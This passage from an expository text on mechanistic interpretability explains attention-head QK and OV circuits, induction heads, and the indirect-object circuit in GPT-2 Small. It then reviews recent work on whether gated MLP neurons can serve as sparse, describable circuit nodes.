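Just as *W*_OV combines a head's value and output matrices, *W*_QK = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K combines its query and key matrices. In a one-layer model, a researcher can multiply both out to the tokens:

- *W*_Eᵀ*W*_QK*W*_E has an entry for every pair of tokens, giving the score when one is the current token and the other comes earlier in the text.
- *W*_U*W*_OV*W*_E also has an entry for every pair, giving the amount by which the first token, if the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of the second.

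Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it moves from there. "Circuit" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because each one is a path through a single head.

To justify treating the two separately, they imagine running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. If we ignore layer normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the model is nonlinear only in how it computes the patterns.

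Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely. The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. If the same head handles "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". The OV circuit then adds the same mixture of "mind" and "bay" in both cases. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

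With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Elhage and colleagues therefore used eigenvalues to summarize whether a head copies, meaning that it makes the tokens it attends to more likely to come next. If *M* is the OV circuit and *Mv* = *λv* for some positive number *λ*, then *v* is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive ones. This is strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

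### Three ways for heads to combine

In a model with two attention layers, the heads in the second layer take input from a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition by which of the later head's matrices acts on the earlier head's output: *W*_Q in Q-composition, *W*_K in K-composition, and *W*_V in V-composition.

V-composition differs from the other two in that we can multiply the pair of heads into one. The first head adds Σₖ *A*¹ⱼₖ *W*¹_OV *x*ₖ to the stream at position *j*. If the second head takes this as part of its value and moves it on to position *i*, the result is

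Σⱼ *A*²ᵢⱼ *W*²_OV (Σₖ *A*¹ⱼₖ *W*¹_OV *x*ₖ) = Σₖ (*A*²*A*¹)ᵢₖ (*W*²_OV *W*¹_OV) *x*ₖ

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single head, with the attention pattern *A*²*A*¹ and the OV matrix *W*²_OV*W*¹_OV. Each row of the combined pattern still sums to one. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. If one head attends to the previous clause and another attends from there to that clause's subject, the virtual head attends to the subject of the previous clause.

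In K-composition, the first head's output instead contributes the term *x*ᵢᵀ*W*²_QK(Σₖ *A*¹ⱼₖ *W*¹_OV *x*ₖ) to the second head's score for position *j*. This term passes through softmax and changes *A*², so the first head's output affects where the second head attends rather than being moved by it. In general, a single head with a fixed QK matrix acting on the original tokens couldn't do the same. Q-composition works the same way, except that the first head's output enters the score through the query.

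GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can form a virtual head. Elhage and colleagues measured how much such pairs contributed in a two-layer model. They recorded the attention patterns and held them fixed, so that heads could interact only through V-composition. They then ran the model repeatedly, each time giving the heads only the outputs saved from the previous run, so that each run allowed paths through one more head than the last. Paths through two heads reduced the loss very little, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models.

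### An induction head, step by step

Their two-layer model used composition mainly to continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and the current token is A, the model predicts B. A single attention layer can't do this for arbitrary tokens. Its heads can find the earlier A by comparing the current A with each earlier token, but the model needs to find B, and B's embedding doesn't show that A came before it.

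Suppose the text is a start token followed by A, B, C, A. Suppose also that the stream, like that of the small model in the last section, has one group of coordinates for the current token and another for the previous token.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before and copies that token into the second group. The stream at B now also contains the information that A came before it.
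2. At the final A, a head in the second layer computes its query from the first group of coordinates, so the query represents A.
3. The same head computes its keys from the second group, so each position's key represents the token before it. This is K-composition with the previous-token head.
4. Query and key match at B alone. If a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0, softmax gives B about 97% of the attention.
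5. The head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B.

| Token | Previous token, from the first layer | Score with the final A | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| A | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| B | A | 5 | 97% |
| C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction heads they studied attend to the start token and add almost nothing. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so the model can apply it to a surname that wasn't in its training data.

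The attention pattern of an induction head explains many predictions by itself, but not how the head found the right position. A researcher who looked at the previous-token head alone would see only that it attends one step back, and would miss its role in induction. Gradient-based methods can miss this role too, because once softmax gives nearly all the attention to one position, small changes in the key hardly affect the result. These methods then attribute little of the result to the token that made the match possible.

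Models that store position in the residual stream can reach the same result by Q-composition. The first head attends from the current A to the earlier A and copies its position. The second head then uses that position in its query to attend to the position after it. The two circuits make the same predictions but have different edges.

### The evidence for induction heads

To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow which don't help predict such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one.

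Elhage and colleagues also tested this explanation against the model's weights. If it is right, the OV circuit of an induction head should copy, and the part of its QK circuit that goes through the previous-token head should match each token with itself. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues. All of the model's induction heads met both conditions to an extreme degree. They considered whether this test was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But they had selected the heads for the size of the composition, and a large matrix product is not especially likely to have positive eigenvalues.

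The original account mismeasured how strongly some heads compose. Elhage and colleagues multiplied two heads' matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For K-composition, the measure was ‖*W*²_QK*W*¹_OV‖ / (‖*W*²_QK‖ ‖*W*¹_OV‖), where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The published diagram showed significant composition with only one head in the first layer. Olah later reported a bug in their software, which had reordered the matrices to save time. Reordering doesn't change a product's eigenvalues, but it can change its Frobenius norm. The faulty measure was high for the connection between an induction head and a previous-token head, and it missed most others. In the corrected diagram, that connection is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the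 last several tokens. The minimal two-head circuit was therefore a simplification even in the model where they found it.

MLP layers and greater depth make this kind of weight analysis much harder. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They argued that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability in models of every size. Removing heads gave them causal evidence in small models without MLP layers, but their evidence for large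 models was mainly correlational.

Later experiments gave causal evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the output of every induction head with zeros. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, these sequences could only be learned from the context, which makes them a favourable case for showing that induction heads matter.

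The definition by behaviour is easy to apply, but in practice it is applied less strictly than it is stated. For example, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) repeats 50 random tokens and scores each head by its average attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. This tests prefix matching but not copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a similar measure was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction heads than one that included the value and output matrices.

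Heads also depend on parts that the simple circuit omits. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing the strongest induction head lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. An accurate account of copying in these models therefore has to include more than attention. The result doesn't show that the MLP layer belongs to the induction circuit, because an MLP layer is much larger than a head and probably does many other things.

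### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit of heads in a model trained on ordinary text. They had GPT-2 Small continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and Wang and colleagues used this difference to measure how much each head contributed.

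They worked backwards from the logits, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement affected only the direct paths from that head to a chosen target, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. If the logit difference fell sharply, the path mattered. They then looked for heads that affected the ones they had just found, and repeated this until they reached the early layers.

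Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, had a large positive effect on the logits. At the final token they attended mostly to "Mary", and their OV matrices copied names. When Wang and colleagues applied these matrices to the residual stream at a name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next they had to explain why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Four earlier heads turned out to affect their queries, and patching these heads increased the attention to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Tracing the values of the S-inhibition heads led to heads that detect the repeated name, and tracing the keys of some of those led to previous-token heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

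| Class | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Final token | Second "John" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
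| Name movers | Final token | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final token | Varies | Replace the name movers if a researcher removes them |

The circuit contains all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers. The second of these, V-composition, hardly mattered in the two-layer model. In this circuit, a duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first, and an S-inhibition head attends from the final token to the second "John". Together they form a virtual head that brings information about the first "John" to the end of the sentence.

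The S-inhibition heads pass on partly the name itself and partly the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals using altered sentences in which one was right and the other wrong, and found that position had the greater effect. The name movers therefore depend mostly on a signal marking the position they should avoid. The induction heads help to supply this position signal, whereas those in the two-layer model predict the next token, which here would mean predicting "went". Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads produce the position signal.

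When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads unexpectedly took over. They identified eight of these backup name movers, only four of which closely resembled name movers before the removal. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Backup heads make it harder to draw a circuit, because a head can be important in the intact model and still appear dispensable when removed, while its replacement appears inactive until the removal.

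When Wang and colleagues held all heads outside the circuit at their average outputs, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's, but they left every MLP layer running. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. Their direct paths between heads could also pass through MLP layers, so an edge in this circuit may include a good deal of computation. The general definition allows whole MLP layers as nodes, but the best-known circuit has only heads as nodes.

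### The same heads on other tasks

A circuit for one kind of sentence would be of limited interest if the model used different heads for everything else. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested whether the model reuses heads in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They first found the same classes of head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, then traced the circuit for a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

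The two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads found in either one (78%). Both begin by detecting a repeated word and end with largely the same heads copying an answer. In between, the indirect-object circuit has three inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the wrong name, and the colour circuit has three "content gatherer" heads, which direct attention towards the right object. The remaining difference is a negative name mover that only the indirect-object circuit uses.

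GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their effect over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does for indirect objects, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This result is better evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap, which depends on how many heads one counts as important. But Merullo and colleagues found essentially no overlap between the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small and the one that other researchers had found for choosing a later year.

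Wang and colleagues summarized the circuit as a short algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. This algorithm should fail if both names occur twice, as they do if we add "Mary was happy" after "store" in the original example. But Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The new circuits they traced for such sentences included every head of the original one. The new circuit shared 92% of its edges with the original when the indirect object occurred twice, and 85% when it occurred three times.

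Run alone, the original circuit did even better on these sentences than the full model. When the indirect object occurred three times, the circuit's logit difference was 3.17, compared with 1.23 for the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The original circuit has paths into the duplicate-detecting heads only from the second mention of the subject, and isolating the circuit blocks all other paths. The heads can then detect only the subject as a repeated name, so the circuit always suppresses the correct name. In the full model, these heads also receive input from the repeated indirect object. The algorithm attributed to the circuit was therefore wrong for the new sentences, even though the list of heads was right.

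Even words that play no part in the algorithm can affect the model's output. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) varied the object that one person gives to the other. GPT-2 Small failed on 93.3% of the sentences with "the keys" and on 7.5% of those with the other seven objects. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. The model may therefore have predicted a continuation such as "gave the keys to the owner" while still giving "Mary" a higher probability than "John". If so, the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names but not whether it produces a name at all.

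A transformer trained only on this task can solve it with far fewer heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the sentences to six symbols, with names drawn from a list of six. A one-layer model with one head did no better than guessing between the two names, but with two heads it was always right. One head raised the scores of both names about equally, while the other mostly raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's, so their effects on the wrong name largely cancelled out. A two-layer model with one head per layer relied mainly on Q- and V-composition.

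Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than any one task requires, because those models have to learn many tasks at once. That seems likely, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the small model never had to handle a new name or sentence structure. The 26 heads in GPT-2 Small work for many names and sentence forms.

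### How much a head can explain

A graph of heads is good at showing how information moves between tokens. In a vision circuit, a weight's position in the grid fixes where information comes from, but a language model has to select the source based on the text, and much of the indirect-object circuit does this. Heads are also convenient nodes because they are the same for every researcher, GPT-2 Small has only 144 of them, and a researcher can replace the output of any one and see what changes.

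But these nodes are much larger than those in a vision circuit. A curve detector has one activation at each position, and a word or phrase describes what it responds to. A head in GPT-2 Small has about 200,000 weights and passes on a vector of 64 numbers, which could carry several unrelated pieces of information. This definition also treats all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer as one node. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says that the obvious candidates for a model's parts, including heads and whole layers, don't always correspond to individual interpretable components.

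Even the two halves of an attention head can develop separately. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) describes an experiment in which Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz, Andrew Saxe and colleagues fixed chosen steps of the induction circuit while a transformer learned to label handwritten characters. They found three subcircuits that the model has to learn: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries with keys, and copying the label to the output. The last two are in the induction head, so a graph with one node per head can't show them as separate steps.

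The edges have a similar weakness. An edge from an S-inhibition head to the queries of a name mover means that changing the first head affects where the second attends. It does not show whether the first head passes on a name, a position or both. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to find out, and the result appears only in the paper's text. In the curve circuit, we can interpret a weight once we know the two features it connects. To interpret a weight between two heads, a researcher must first break the heads' outputs into smaller parts, and the same is true of the thousands of neurons inside each MLP layer.

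## Using the model's own neurons as nodes

MLP neurons are the smallest ready-made parts of a language model. A circuit that uses them as nodes, with edges computed from virtual weights, most closely resembles a vision circuit. Much of the field stopped using neurons as nodes around 2023, when most neurons seemed to have no clear meaning. In 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake, and by then the typical neuron had also changed.

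### A gated neuron

The MLP neuron described so far takes one weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a function similar to the ReLU. In most current models, a neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies them. The Llama and OLMo models use a version called SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a close variant. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write what one such neuron adds to the residual stream *x* as

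Swish(*w*_gate·*x*) × (*w*_up·*x*) × *w*_out

where Swish(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). For large positive *z*, Swish is almost equal to *z*. For large negative *z*, it is almost zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The gate weights therefore largely decide whether the neuron is on, and the up weights decide how strongly it acts and in which direction. The product of the two factors is the neuron's activation, a single number that may be positive or negative. It multiplies *w*_out, a vector that stays the same for every text.

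| Gate sum | Up sum | Swish of the gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.7 |

A ReLU channel either adds its effect in proportion to its activation or adds nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract *w*_out, which reverses its effect on the logits. A strongly negative activation therefore matters as much as a strongly positive one, and it may occur in quite different texts. For this reason, researchers now describe the two signs separately. Cammarata calls each sign a pole.

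Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in the 28th layer of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activations are negative when its gate is open, so −*w*_out is the direction that promotes "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name, so a researcher who relied on that description could miss the neuron's effect.

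Separating a neuron's positive and negative activations may still be too coarse, because either sign can come about in two ways. Gerstner and Schütze therefore sorted activations by the signs of both the gate sum and the up sum, using about 20 million tokens of text and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that closely matches the token "again", while its gate and up weights both point away from "again". In 67.7% of cases, this neuron had a positive gate sum and a negative up sum, even though the two sets of weights are so similar that the sums would be expected to share a sign most of the time. The next word in those cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's connection to "again" appeared only when both sums were negative, in 17% of cases. The two negatives multiply to a positive activation, which raises the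 logit of "again" after words like "once". A tool that recorded only the largest positive activations would have shown cases with two positive sums, in which Gerstner and Schütze saw no pattern.

There is some evidence that the small activations from a nearly closed gate, on the negative side of the curve, affect the model's abilities. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* reports an experiment that set only the negative inputs of the nonlinearity to zero in a small set of neurons with unusually distributed values. This made the model's grammar much worse. Doing the same to a much larger set of other neurons, chosen to raise the model's overall error equally, left grammar largely intact but did more harm on tests of other abilities.

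Gating also changes the edges by giving an earlier neuron two virtual weights to each later one, *w*_gate·*w*_out and *w*_up·*w*_out. Their effects multiply, much as the query and key do in an attention score.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

*Towards monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. It compared these neurons with more than 4,000 features that a second network had learned from their activations. A human rater scored both without knowing which was which. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The learned features scored much higher.

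In the same year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* tried to explain every neuron in the largest version of GPT-2 automatically. GPT-4 read passages where a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of the neurons are interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 considered well explained, and found that even these were far from accurate in predicting when the neurons activate.

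These results depended on the explainer as well as the neurons. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's and covered only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and we can't tell which from the passages alone. Neurons also differ between layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found many neurons in early layers that each responded to a large collection of unrelated word fragments. In the middle layers, it found neurons that seemed to represent one thing, such as that the text is Python code, although it did not call this proven.

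By 2026 the case for using neurons as nodes consisted of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small part of them matters for any one token or task. The second is that we can describe in a short text when a neuron fires and what it does. The third is that neurons compose into circuits that a person can read. These claims are separate because a model could be sparse and still have neurons we can't describe, and perfect descriptions of every neuron would not by themselves explain how thousands of them work together on one sentence.

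### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, at every layer and for every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

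That figure covers only the experts that the router chooses. The model also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts its neurons too, and finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. When the paper ranks all the active neurons together instead, the model needs only 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

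They then applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of these were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. Among the Gemma 3 models the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed went up:

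| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of nodes in a circuit matters more than their share of the total, because somebody has to understand each one. No one can read a graph with 286,000 nodes for a single token. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the large models because they start from a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and staying within it requires more precision.

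A much smaller set of neurons may be enough if the question is narrower. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though a plural noun stands nearer to the verb. Their measure *m* was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They ranked all neurons by their estimated effect on *m*, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and kept the top *k*. On 40 new pairs, they held every other neuron at its average activation and calculated

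faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with no neurons) / (*m* of the model − *m* with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their averages. A circuit that does everything the model does scores 1. They also tried the reverse, holding the circuit's neurons at their averages and letting the others run, which should leave nothing of the preference if the circuit is complete.

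About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position where it was active, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower. They got similar results with two Gemma 2 models. On this task, circuits built from neurons needed no more nodes than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers had adopted because they thought neurons were unsuitable.

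Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output matrix mixes all the neurons together, and the resulting coordinates have no privileged basis. Circuits made from them had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from the activations.

The rest of the improvement came from a better estimate of each neuron's effect. A common estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the derivative of *m* with respect to it, but this can be inaccurate when the function is strongly curved. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which takes derivatives of a simplified model. The simplified model holds the attention patterns, the divisor in the normalization, and the curved part of Swish fixed at their values on the current text. A neuron's activation then becomes *sgu*, where *g* is the gate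 sum, *u* is the up sum, and *s* is a constant.

Because *g* and *u* both depend on the stream, multiplying the stream by the derivative of *sgu* gives *s*(*gu* + *ug*), which is twice the activation. This would double a path's apparent contribution each time the path went through a gated neuron. RelP halves the derivative at each such product, so the contributions add up to the right total. It needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the method it replaced.

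The two results, 200 neurons for a task and 286,000 for a token, are compatible. The agreement task measures only the difference between two words in sentences built from a template, so anything that raises "do" and "does" equally cancels out. Loss on ordinary text depends on every aspect of every prediction. The studies of loss also set unused neurons to zero, while the neurons outside the agreement circuit still supply their average activations, which contain whatever the sentences have in common. The agreement circuit has only neurons as nodes, so all the attention heads keep running, and the circuit depends on them without explaining what they do.

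### How well a description fits a neuron

Cammarata's essay deals mainly with whether people can describe neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on which activations one ignores as too weak.

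A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Some of its other responses looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it examined only the text before each activation. He attributes most of the responses that still seem to be a mixture to neurons gradually expanding what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

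The 1.7% and 90% figures for interpretable neurons aren't directly comparable, because the models are different, the explainers are better, and the standard has changed. The 2023 score required an explanation to predict activations, while a person judging whether a list of passages has a common theme can be generous. Some researchers found the essay unconvincing. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounted to little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure doesn't directly answer Cammarata's, because researchers can name what a neuron responds to without knowing how the model uses it.

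Tigges and colleagues made the claim easier to test. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and other models had to use these descriptions in three ways:

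- Detection: decide whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: predict the activation token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Synthesis: write new text that makes the neuron fire. The results excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

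Detection is the weakest of these tests. Random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado, so even a vague description would succeed. Simulation is much harder because it requires predicting the right strength at the right token, and it measures how much the errors degrade the model's performance. But the 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on the strongest activations, and that descriptions also fit these best. They report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

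The router may also explain some of the neurons' selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them. When an ordinary clustering method sorted the same tokens into groups, the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. The result may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing, and inneratom-ai has not run this check there.

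Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what a neuron adds to the stream. They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, a method that averages derivatives over many token positions to get one matrix per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Each matrix translates a vector in the middle of the model into the concepts it represents. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

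Their count would not include the "John" neuron, which fires for two unrelated things, a computer program and an evangelist, but does the same thing in both cases. By the older definition, it is polysemantic. The distinction is useful for building a circuit because if the earlier of two neurons always contributes one concept, the weight between them is ambiguous only on the later neuron's side. It also helps that a neuron's output means much the same at different depths, since an edge in a transformer can skip dozens of layers.

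The J-lens is imperfect, however. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions add very noisy derivatives to its average, and they developed a new version partly to discard them. An error in the translation could hide a second concept or show one that isn't there.

In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the descriptions were useful in practice. Without training anything, they picked neurons by their descriptions, their outputs and the passages that activated them most strongly. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. These results indirectly support describability, since badly described neurons would probably have failed at both tasks.

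A description might still hold only for the kind of text that produced it. testingthewaters (2026) raised this objection to the work by Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. One purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on harder material, such as random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, system prompts, and prompts designed to make a model break its rules. It also suggests that an explanation of what the model will do should, at a minimum, be more informative than just reading the prompt.

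OpenAI had given a similar warning in 2023 that its own explanations described correlations, so even those with high scores could fail on unusual text. The synthesis test partly addresses this, because it uses new passages that were not in the corpus. But those passages are written to fit the description, so they can show that text fitting the description is enough to make the neuron fire, not what else might do so.

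*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that high average scores for automatic descriptions do not guarantee that researchers have recovered anything the model learned or uses. It studied sparse autoencoders, but its recommendation to run the same tests on randomized models makes as much sense for neurons.

### The car circuit, read again

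The best argument in *Zoom In* against treating neurons as nodes was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network was storing the car feature there for later use, some later neuron should take input from those neurons, with weights that add up the car signal and cancel the dog signals.

Cammarata objects that no neuron in the network treats the combination as a car feature, so the connections from cars to dog neurons need another explanation. He proposes ordinary generalization and composition. This was also the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah had published, and he knows of no others from anyone else.

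He gives a similar account of the neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to the news report on his essay, he now believes it responds to a V shape that the two have in common. If so, the neuron detects a single visual feature that people have no word for. Researchers should be careful with explanations of this sort, since almost any two pictures share some shape. If this one is right, the neuron should respond to a V shape that has no other features of a cat or a car, which is easy to test.

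Retraining provides more general evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he then varied the network's size by a factor of 300, the neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things.

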